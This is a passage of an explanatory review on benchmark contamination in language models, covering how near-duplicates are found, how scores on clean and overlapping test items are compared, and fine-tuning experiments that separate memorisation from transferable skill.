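If r is 1%, the chance is 1% when one text is checked and 63% when 100 are checked. Studies that check different numbers of texts will therefore report different contamination rates even for the same data.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. But false alarms, which raise the rates, also accumulate as the search goes deeper. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

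The CodeForces figure is less certain. With 100 texts from each of five training sets for 468 problems, the judge would have seen about 234,000 pairs. The two models together confirmed 1,150, or 0.5%. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% after both checks would produce that many even if there were no real duplicates, and a few dozen hand-labelled pairs can't rule out a rate that low. Many of the pairs are certainly real, including one where both problems have Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes under the same rules. Checking several hundred confirmed pairs by hand would show what share are real.

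### Copying the nearest answer

An earlier method avoids both the judge and the need to define a duplicate. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, studied eleven data sets for classification and question answering. They ran a nearest-neighbour baseline, like the one that copied answers about peaches from pears, and compared it with a fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large:

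| Data set | Task | Random guessing (%) | Copying the nearest answer (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Identify the topic of a news story | 25.7 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| SST-2 | Decide whether a film review is favourable | 48.9 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.9 |
| ANLI | The same, with examples written to fool models | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
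| WinoGrande | Fill a gap using common sense | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.4 |

Copying worked best on everyday text, such as news and reviews, and did barely better than guessing on examples people had designed to be hard. Kambhatla and colleagues point out that the everyday data sets also have the easiest tasks, so the source of the text may not explain the difference.

Another measure is each test item's average similarity to its five nearest training examples. This score depends heavily on training set size. For AG News, it was 0.75 with all the training data and 0.55 with 1,000 examples, so it isn't a fair way to compare data sets of different sizes.

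The result also depends on the choice of embedding. With embeddings from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, copying was right 89.1% of the time, up from 45.9%, because fine-tuning had moved examples with the same answer closer together. The higher figure therefore reflects what the model had learned about the task, and a researcher who wants to measure overlap should use general embeddings.

Kambhatla and colleagues then divided the test items by whether the nearest training example had the same answer as the test item. On AG News, the fine-tuned model scored 98.4% on items where the answers matched and 69.5% on the rest. On WinoGrande, the two scores were almost equal. On ANLI, a close neighbour with a different answer seemed to mislead the model. Among items with such a mismatch, the model scored 49.2% on the 30% with the most similar neighbours and 60.3% on the 30% with the least similar.

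Some of these gaps may come from bad labels. Kambhatla and colleagues looked at 100 items, drawn from five data sets, for which copying failed, and most had an ambiguous or incorrect label on one side of the pair. The method quickly shows whether similarity helps on a data set, but it can't show that a particular item has a duplicate. For example, two news stories about the same insurance company can both belong under "business" without being duplicates.

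### Where contamination ends

Because Spiesberger and colleagues count any training problem that teaches enough to solve the test problem, their duplicates include more general problems. They sorted a sample of the confirmed pairs by type:

| How the training problem relates to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
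| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Asks for the opposite | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Few people would dispute counting the first three rows, but they cover only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The headline rates therefore depend heavily on whether the last two rows should count.

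The argument for counting near-duplicates as contamination is that they make a benchmark a worse measure of what it is supposed to test. For example, one MBPP problem asks whether two lists have any element in common, and a training example shows how to list all the common elements. A model that has learned the training example only has to check whether the resulting list is empty, so its right answer is poor evidence that it could have worked out a method by itself. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts solution fragments and discussions if they point towards the right answer. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar to test items brought no gain comparable to that from duplicates, which supports treating duplicates as a separate category.

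The objection is that this definition counts ordinary teaching examples as duplicates. MBPP consists of problems that a beginner can solve, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, and a short C function with the formula counts as a duplicate. Teaching programming requires examples like these, so the 100% rate for MBPP partly reflects how common its problems are. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably want to train models on every common task, but reply that developers should then say so, and that good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

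The definition is also hard to apply consistently. Another MBPP problem is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is a standard exercise, to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, but the model still has to come up with that replacement. The instructions for the final check were also looser than the stated definition, because the training problem only had to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if that was not enough to solve it.

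Yang and colleagues do not settle a similar case. A GSM8K test question gives Emil's current age and says that at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training question has the same structure but is about Diane, who is 16 and will be 30. The test answer is 50 and the training answer is 47, so a model that repeats the memorised answer gets the test question wrong, but it could still get it right by repeating the memorised steps with the new numbers.

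As with the splits, the answer depends on the claim being tested. Diane's question is legitimate practice for routine sums about ages, but it gives the model the method if the claim is that it can work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. Similarly, the last two rows of the table matter little to someone who wants a model to write everyday Python functions, but a great deal to someone testing whether it can devise algorithms.

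### Setting and reporting a threshold

A researcher can set a threshold for a particular benchmark as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the definition of a duplicate, with example pairs on both sides of the line, before looking at any results.
2. Reword and translate some test items, add them to a sample of the training data, and record how many each search method finds.
3. Retrieve a fixed number of the closest training texts for each test item, such as 100, and group the pairs by similarity. Have two people independently label a random sample from each group, without seeing the judge's answers.
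4. Set the threshold below the lowest group that contains duplicates, and check another sample from just under it. If a random sample of n pairs contains no duplicates, the true rate is probably below 3/n, or 3% for 100 pairs.
5. Run the judge on the pairs above the threshold, then hand-check random samples of the pairs it accepted and the pairs it rejected. If the result is the share of items with at least one duplicate, the expected number of false alarms per item has to be well below one. With 500 pairs per item, that means a false-alarm rate far below 0.2%.
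6. Report the definition, the share of the training data searched, the embedding model, the search depth, the threshold, and the judge's instructions and error rates. Give the results for several thresholds and for each type of duplicate. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) also lists exact matches, shared word runs, embedding matches and judged matches separately, so readers can see what each method adds.

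A test item with no match can then count as clean, but only for that definition, that depth and the part of the training data that the search covered.

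## Scoring overlapping and clean test items separately

A search for near-duplicates sorts the test items into groups, and researchers can then score each group separately without training anything new. The overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by the size of each group:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Here each w is a group's share of the test items, and each a is the model's accuracy on that group. Very different group scores can give the same total. In this invented example, two new versions of a model improve in different ways:

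| Group of test items | Share of the test | Original model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a training question | 30% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Shares only an answer with training | 40% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Shares neither | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 38% | 44% | 44% |

Version A has improved at recognising old questions, while version B answers three times as many of the new ones. Both gain 6 points overall, so they would tie in a ranking by total score.

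The total also depends on the mix of items. Repeated questions make up 30% of this test but supply 21 of the original model's 38 points. If they made up 60% of the test and the other groups 20% each, the same model would score 51%.

### Three sets of factual questions

Lewis and colleagues divided three question-answering data sets in this way. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search engines, and TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. All three use a random split and contain no exact duplicates.

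A program found the shared answers by converting answers to lower case, removing punctuation and articles such as "the", and looking for each test answer among the training answers. Finding repeated questions needed human judgement. For 1,000 questions from each test set, three experts looked through up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer. They marked any that asked the same thing and had the same answer. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed on 93%.

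| Share of test items (%) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer occurs in training | 63.6 | 71.7 | 57.9 |
| Question has a paraphrase in training | 32.5 | 33.6 | 27.5 |

TriviaQA's figure for answers is higher partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 wordings per answer, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so each answer has more chances to match. The figures for questions are probably slightly too low. When a test question had more than 50 candidates, the experts saw only those that shared the most words with it, and could have missed a heavily reworded duplicate.

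In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and 5 required more understanding of language.

Lewis and colleagues then compared three types of system. Open-book models search Wikipedia for relevant passages and use them to answer. Closed-book models have only what they learned in training. Nearest-neighbour baselines copy a training answer. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on Natural Questions:

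| System | Type | All | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Open-book | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | Open-book | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | Closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART-large | Closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | Baseline | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
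| Nearest neighbour, shared words | Baseline | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The baselines necessarily score zero in the last column. BART could in principle produce any answer, but it did hardly better there, and its total was almost the same as the better baseline's. It scored 67.6% on repeated questions, which, given their share of the test, account for 22 of its 26.5 points. For Fusion-in-Decoder, they account for about 23 of 51.4.

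The ranking of the models also depends on the group. T5 is the best model on repeated questions, 6 points ahead of Fusion-in-Decoder, but it is 25 points behind when neither the question nor the answer occurs in training. Someone choosing a model for new questions would underestimate Fusion-in-Decoder's advantage if they looked only at its 15-point lead in total score.

The contrast between open-book and closed-book models doesn't hold on every dataset, though. On WebQuestions, T5 and RAG have nearly equal total scores, and on items that share neither a question nor an answer with the training data, they score 22.0% and 21.1%.

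### Degrees of overlap

Two groups are not always enough, because overlap can be partial. Elangovan and colleagues found the most similar training item for each test item, measured by the cosine similarity of their word counts. They then fine-tuned BERT on each data set and scored it on four bands of similarity:

| Task | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
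| Finding gene names (F1) | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| Finding chemical names in patents (F1) | no items | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Judging film reviews (accuracy) | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |

Scores mostly rise with similarity. The drop at the end of the first row comes from a band with only 47 of the 5,000 test items, and six of those account for most of the fall in recall. All six have an exact copy of their text in the training data, so BERT could fail even on text it had trained on.

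When Elangovan and colleagues used four equal groups instead, the gene-name scores rose steadily from 75.4 to 85.9. The film-review scores stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%, with no clear trend. The similarity measure may be part of the reason, because it ignores very common words. It gives "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" the highest possible similarity, although one review is favourable and the other isn't.

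They also tested the effect of dividing sentences from the same document between training and test data. The task was to decide whether a sentence describes a relation between two proteins. Keeping each document's sentences together lowered the F1 of three models by 13 to 14 points, and the best model fell from 77.9 to 64.4. All the protein names had been replaced with neutral labels, so the models could not have memorised which proteins are related. They had probably relied on sentences they had seen in training, since many sentences appear several times with different pairs of proteins marked.

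Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, looked for overlap with pretraining data. A Winograd question asks whom or what a pronoun refers to, as in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." They searched the pretraining text for sentences with the same two key phrases, here "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", in the same order and within ten words of each other. The table gives accuracy on test items with and without such a match, with the number of items in brackets:

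| Benchmark | BERT, match | BERT, no match | RoBERTa, match | RoBERTa, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 79.2% (53) | 69.5% (220) | 91.7% (252) | 85.7% (21) |
| DPR | 86.9% (246) | 83.9% (318) | 94.1% (306) | 91.8% (258) |
| Winogrande | 59.1% (220) | 53.7% (1,047) | 55.8% (317) | 50.6% (950) |
| KnowRef-60K | 69.6% (745) | 67.4% (2,316) | 76.1% (770) | 76.8% (2,291) |

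Emami and colleagues built the last benchmark from Reddit comments to reduce overlap, and it shows the smallest gaps. They report the six gaps on the other benchmarks as statistically significant, but in a standard test on the counts in the table, none of them is significant at the usual 5% level. RoBERTa's 6-point gap on the first benchmark depends on 21 items. It got 18 of them right, and two more right answers would have reversed the gap. The evidence is better for BERT on Winogrande, where the gap grew to 12.6 points for the 92 items with closer matches.

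On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the closest matches gave RoBERTa no advantage. Many were exact copies of the test sentence, which don't show who the pronoun refers to. A looser match such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" does help, because "she" can only be Melissa. A researcher who counted only exact copies would have concluded that overlap made no difference on this benchmark.

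### Groups that differ in difficulty

The score gap between overlapping and clean items may partly reflect other differences between the two groups, such as difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80% on overlapping items and 50% on clean ones, while a similar model that has never trained on this data scores 60% and 45%. The second model has a 15-point gap without any overlap, because the clean items are harder, so overlap accounts for only half of the first model's 30-point gap. Emami and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results.

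Lewis and colleagues note that the new answers in their test data are likely to be rarer, because common answers such as countries, whole numbers and famous people usually occur in training. Questions with rarer answers tend to be harder, probably most of all for closed-book models, since an open-book model can look up an obscure fact. Obscure facts may therefore explain part of T5's fall from 77.2% to 9.4%. They are a weaker explanation for BART's fall from 67.6% on repeated questions to 10.2% on new questions with old answers, because the answers in both groups occur in training.

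The groups can also contain different proportions of positive items. In one of Elangovan and colleagues' data sets, a model has to pick out articles about interactions between proteins. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that such articles make up about 9% of the quarter of test items least similar to the training data, and about 20% of the most similar quarter. That difference could make F1 higher in the most similar quarter even if overlap had no effect.

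Clean items are sometimes easier than overlapping ones, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of overlap alone. Hartill and colleagues trained a model that scored 55.6% on all the CommonsenseQA questions and 60.7% on the clean ones. If overlap alone caused this difference, it would have to have lowered the model's score.

Faulty grading is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such faults in the original SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and automatic tests check the result. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others accepted only one interpretation of an ambiguous task description. A model that had memorised the original fix would pass these tests, but one that wrote an equally good fix might fail. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems to produce a more reliable set, SWE-bench Verified.

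### Scoring the same clean items twice

Hartill and colleagues avoided comparing unequal groups by scoring the same clean items before and after adding training data. Since the items don't change, differences in difficulty cannot cause a change in score.

Hartill and colleagues started with BART, the model that had done poorly on new questions in Lewis and colleagues' tests. They trained one version on a collection of existing question-answering data sets, and another on the same collection plus two artificial data sets that give practice in simple numerical reasoning. The first artificial data set contains short passages about American football, with questions such as which team had the fewest field goal yards. The second contains bare expressions such as "argmin(undergrass 11952 bussu 3315)", where the right answer is "bussu", the word with the smaller number. They trained each version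 three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

Neither version was trained on any of the seven test benchmarks. The extra training should help with one of them, DROP, because its questions require counting, comparing or simple arithmetic based on a passage. It should not help with another, NewsQA, which contains ordinary questions about news articles.

To find clean items, they compared every test item e with every training item t:

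similarity(e, t) = 100 × [cos(question of e, question of t) + cos(answer of e, answer of t)] / 2

The question part includes any passage or list of options. The test question "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and the training question "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" both have the answer "barometer". They have few consecutive words in common, but their similarity is 95.

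Hartill and colleagues then looked for a similarity threshold below which a training item was very unlikely to give away the answer. They tried different values, reading the ten most similar remaining pairs for each benchmark, and chose 60 because none of the pairs they read at that value gave away an answer and enough test items remained. All the pairs that seemed to give away an answer had similarities well above 60.

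As a further precaution, they removed test items whose answer shared a word with the answer of the most similar training item. For example, one test question asks which series made the name Cullen popular (answer: "Twilight"). The most similar training question, with a similarity just under 60, is about the video game *Twilight Princess*. The two questions have little in common, but the shared word was enough for the test item to be removed.

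These are the results on the items that passed both filters:

| Benchmark | Clean items | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 652 of 3,277 | 41.7 | 45.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 to +7.0 |
| ROPES | 197 of 1,688 | 41.9 | 52.6 | +10.7 | +4.8 to +16.7 |
| DROP-CS (altered DROP items) | 110 of 478 | 38.5 | 42.2 | +3.7 | −3.6 to +10.9 |
| NewsQA | 759 of 4,341 | 53.4 | 51.4 | −2.0 | −5.8 to +1.8 |
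| PIQA | 588 of 1,838 | 60.3 | 60.4 | +0.1 | −4.8 to +4.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 129 of 1,221 | 60.7 | 61.0 | +0.3 | −10.2 to +10.8 |
| QASC | 99 of 926 | 36.4 | 33.7 | −2.7 | −9.9 to +4.5 |

Only the gains on DROP and ROPES are statistically significant. ROPES questions are about the effects of a described situation. In one question, Seattle has installed wind and solar farms while St. Louis has built a coal-fired power plant, and the model has to decide which city has less sulphur oxide in its air. Practice in comparing "more" and "less" might help with that, whereas a stored answer about football probably wouldn't. These gains are good evidence that a small model can learn something from new training data that helps it answer quite different questions.

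The result doesn't contradict BART's 0.8% on Natural Questions, where BART had to answer from facts it had already stored. DROP and ROPES supply a passage with the necessary information, so the model needs a method for working out the answer more than a stored fact.

The design also removes much of the uncertainty about pretraining, because both versions started from the same pretrained BART and had access to whatever it had memorised. The extra data could still have made some of that knowledge easier to use.

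On DROP, the gain was 6.3 points across all items and 3.8 points without the overlapping ones. Memorised answers may explain part of the difference, but the two figures again come from different sets of items. On ROPES, the gain was 10.7 points with or without the overlapping items.

### What the method leaves open

The strict filters left few items. On CommonsenseQA, the confidence interval includes both a loss of 10 points and a gain of 10, so "no significant change" is very weak evidence that nothing changed. The interval for DROP only just excludes zero.

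Hartill and colleagues also left out every DROP item whose answer is a number. Common answers such as 1, 2 and 5 occur so often in training that the filters would have removed most of these items, and the ones left would have been unusual. The DROP result therefore covers only questions answered in words, which is a considerable limitation for a test of numerical reasoning.

The threshold of 60 depends on what a few people noticed in a small number of pairs. They read only the most similar pairs below it, so they could have missed duplicates that rank lower. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates at moderate similarities, which suggests that a threshold of 60 may not exclude every near-duplicate, although they used a different embedding model and studied a different kind of problem.

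Averaging the question and answer similarities can hide overlap that lowers a model's score. If a training question has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the test question but its answer has a similarity of only 0.2 to the test answer, the pair scores 55 and the item counts as clean, even though the training question could lead the model to a wrong answer. Hartill and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't identify this kind of overlap, and so can't explain the falls in score on NewsQA and QASC.

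The answer filter is also limited because it checks only the most similar training item. Many of the clean items would therefore belong in Lewis and colleagues' middle group, which contains new questions whose answers appear in training. Removing every test item whose answer occurred anywhere in training would have left too few items.

Finally, the artificial football passages are designed to resemble those in DROP, so a clean DROP item may need the same steps as a training item, just as the sums about Emil's and Diane's ages do. The gain on ROPES is stronger evidence of transfer because the situations in ROPES are much less like the training material.

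### A check on a 2026 model

Anthropic scored its model Claude Mythos Preview on clean test items and reported the results in the system card it published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic removes known benchmark material from its training data but still found signs of memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench. On one problem, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the official solution.

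To find such cases, Anthropic had another Claude model compare each attempted fix with the official fix and estimate the probability that the attempt was memorised. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments in the code. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, the problem counted as possibly memorised for all models.

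| Benchmark | Problems | Mythos Preview, all items | Claude Opus 4.6, all items | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead was smallest on Multilingual, and even if the largest reduction occurred there, 6 points would remain. The lead was still substantial when Anthropic tried the full range of thresholds.

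As Anthropic put flagged problems back into the test, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems were therefore harder than the rest for the older models but not for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says is consistent with the model having memorised some of them.

This filter sorts problems by the models' answers, whereas the earlier studies sorted them by what was in the training data. A failed attempt is less likely to resemble the official fix, so the filter tends to remove problems that at least one model solved. It also misses cases where a model has memorised the idea behind a fix but writes the code differently. The result is good evidence that copied code doesn't explain most of the lead, but weaker evidence about other kinds of overlap.

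*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tests for memorisation more directly. It gives models only the description of a bug and asks which file contains the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Here too the groups may differ in difficulty, since some projects have file names that are easier to guess.

Anthropic made the overlapping and clean items more alike for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It had found most of the questions and answers in its training data, so people rewrote 100 items to change the right answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

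A model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on the rewritten items. However, these items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation. Anthropic could not write enough equally difficult variants for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left its score out of the system card.

Later system cards contain less of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives only total SWE-bench scores and refers readers to the Mythos Preview check, which can't show what a newer model has memorised. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also gives only totals for SWE-bench. It reports 91.3% on a set of research mathematics problems from June 2026, but says the training data may include some of their sources.

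The September card treats overlap differently on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when the model can search the web. Another model reviews the transcripts for answers taken from pages about the exam, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong instead of removing them. This gives a lower score than removal would. If 3 of 100 answers came from such pages and 60 of the other 97 were right, the score would be 61.9% with the three removed and 60% with them marked wrong.

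## Training with and without the overlapping data

Scoring clean items separately can mislead, because the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest and the search may have missed some duplicates. A researcher who can train the model can avoid both problems by training it twice, once with a set of overlapping examples and once without, and giving both versions the same test items. Any duplicates that nobody found then affect both versions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses this comparison to define inflation as a contaminated model scoring higher on the benchmark than a clean one would. Hartill and colleagues' before-and-after comparison was similar, but it varied practice in a skill instead of overlap.

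### Seen items, unseen items and a control benchmark

The full design has four steps:

1. Split a benchmark's items into two halves.
2. Add duplicates of the items in one half to the training data. These are the seen items, even if the model trains only on reworded versions of them.
3. Test the model on the original items from both halves, and on a control benchmark, which is a second test of the same ability that doesn't overlap with the training data.
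4. Repeat this with a clean run, in which other examples take the place of the duplicates, so that both runs have the same number of examples.

Spiesberger and colleagues followed the first three steps in one set of experiments and all four in another. In a clean run, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 10,000 examples that included no murder mysteries, and its accuracy on one half of a murder-mystery benchmark still rose from 51.2% to 59.0%. When the training data included duplicates of the other half, accuracy on the first half reached 68.9%. This is 9.9 points above the clean run, whereas a comparison with the original model would have suggested that the duplicates added 17.7 points. The two halves can also differ in difficulty. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 4 points higher on the half that was later duplicated, so each half needs its own comparison with the clean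 run.

If G is the gain over the clean run on each set of items, the gain on seen items divides roughly into three parts:

memory of particular items ≈ G(seen) − G(unseen)

skill specific to the benchmark ≈ G(unseen) − G(control)

skill that carries over ≈ G(control)

This assumes that the effects add up, and that a real improvement would raise the control score as much as the benchmark score. The second assumption often fails, so the pattern of gains is usually more informative than the exact figures:

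| Seen half | Unseen half | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Same | The model memorised particular items |
| Higher | Higher | Same | It learned something that helps only on this benchmark, or the control could not register the improvement |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | It learned a skill or a format that the control also requires |
| Same | Same | Same | It learned nothing useful from the duplicates, or already knew it |
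| Lower | Lower | Same | It picked up habits that don't suit the test |

Spiesberger and colleagues call the second pattern shallow generalisation, a gain that reaches unseen items of one benchmark but not other benchmarks of the same ability. The model does generalise, because it gets new items right. A random split rewards this kind of gain, since its training and test sets are related in the same way as the seen and unseen halves of the benchmark. *When Benchmarks Leak* even counts such training as contamination, at what it calls the domain level. By that definition, the ordinary practice of training on one part of a benchmark and testing on another contaminates the test.

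### Fine-tuning on duplicates

In the first set of experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of problems from three benchmarks. The murder mysteries in MuSR are long stories that a program generates from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. The team made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree. In some versions they also changed facts that don't affect the answer, such as the innocent suspect's motive. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For the programming problems in MBPP, they reworded the tasks and had a language model write different solutions.

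The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where there were several versions. Every item counts as unseen for a model that trained on no duplicates.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
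| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, reworded only | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Semantic duplicates, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
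| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, both halves gained about 20 points and the control's score didn't change, which is the pattern of shallow generalisation. The two halves differed by less than a point in every version, even with exact copies. Remembering particular mysteries therefore contributed almost nothing, and the model must have learned something that helps with these mysteries in general.

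On ZebraLogic, only exact copies clearly helped. Training on the semantic duplicates with all three changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different in style from the test. The experiment is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained copies of many "unseen" puzzles.

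The MBPP results differ by type of duplicate. Exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by 2.4, and lowered it on the control, HumanEval, as we would expect if the model had memorised them. Semantic duplicates raised the seen half by 8.7 points, the unseen half by 7.2 and HumanEval by 11.7. Each half has about 210 items, so each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the gain of 7.2 could be chance. The HumanEval gain is a little over two standard errors. If it is real, a likely cause is that the semantic duplicates were good material for teaching programming in general. The team had asked for solutions that took a different approach from the original and from one another, with a comment above each line to explain it.

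### Doubts about "shallow"

A flat control score is good evidence of shallow generalisation only if getting better at the skill would have raised that score. Two of the three controls probably fail this condition, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing scores about 24%, so a model could become much better at simple murder mysteries and still fail at these harder ones. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so getting better at logic puzzles would do little to raise a model's score. HumanEval is the only control that closely matches its benchmark and on which the model scored well from the start, and the gain from semantic duplicates carried over to it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that future studies choose a control that is from the same field as the benchmark and on which the model scores well above chance.

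The training examples also contained more than the problems. Olmo 3 Instruct isn't a reasoning model, so Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, write out its reasoning for each training problem, and Olmo 3 trained on that reasoning. To see how much the teacher mattered, they repeated the MuSR experiment with a weaker one:

| MuSR accuracy (%) | Teacher: Claude Opus 4.5 | Teacher: GPT-4.1 mini |
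|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 91.6 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Olmo 3 after training on exact copies | 87.1 | 82.5 |
| Olmo 3 after training on semantic duplicates | 85.8–86.8 | 81.3–82.4 |

After training with either teacher, Olmo 3 scored slightly below that teacher. This suggests it learned to imitate the teacher's method for solving a mystery, such as checking each suspect's means, motive and opportunity in turn. Such a method would help equally with seen and unseen mysteries, which fits the results. The method is worth learning, and a different set of mysteries that the model can sometimes solve would fairly test whether it carries over.

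The comparison with similar texts was meant to check that training on just any text about the same topic wouldn't have the same effect. It can't show this for MuSR, because even the closest texts in Olmo 3's data were nothing like a MuSR mystery. The comparison is better for MBPP, because the training data contains many short programming problems, but it gave only one result there.

A more informative run would have used newly generated murder mysteries that duplicate no test item, with reasoning from the same teacher. It would probably have produced much the same gain, since the unseen half gained as much as the seen half. In that case, the gain would come from practice with this type of problem, and duplicates would be only one source of that practice. Anyone who reads a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning would still be misled, and removing every duplicate from the training data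 wouldn't prevent that.

### Duplicates at an estimated natural rate

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the 0.1% of training data closest to a test item were duplicates of that item, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts. They applied this rate to MuSR, where the only duplicates in the fine-tuning data would be the ones they added.

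They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, for ten passes through the data. In the clean run, all 10,000 were free of duplicates. In the other two runs, 500 of the 10,000 were either semantic duplicates or exact copies, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. These are the accuracies after the tenth pass:

| MuSR accuracy (%) | Before | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
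|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with the clean run, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points, all statistically significant. For Qwen3, exact copies raised accuracy on the seen half by 38.8 points and on the unseen half by 6.6, so about 32 points came from remembering particular mysteries. With semantic duplicates, the gains were 13.2 and 9.9 points, so only about 3 points came from memory. Searching only for items with suspiciously high scores would easily find the exact copies but could miss the semantic duplicates.

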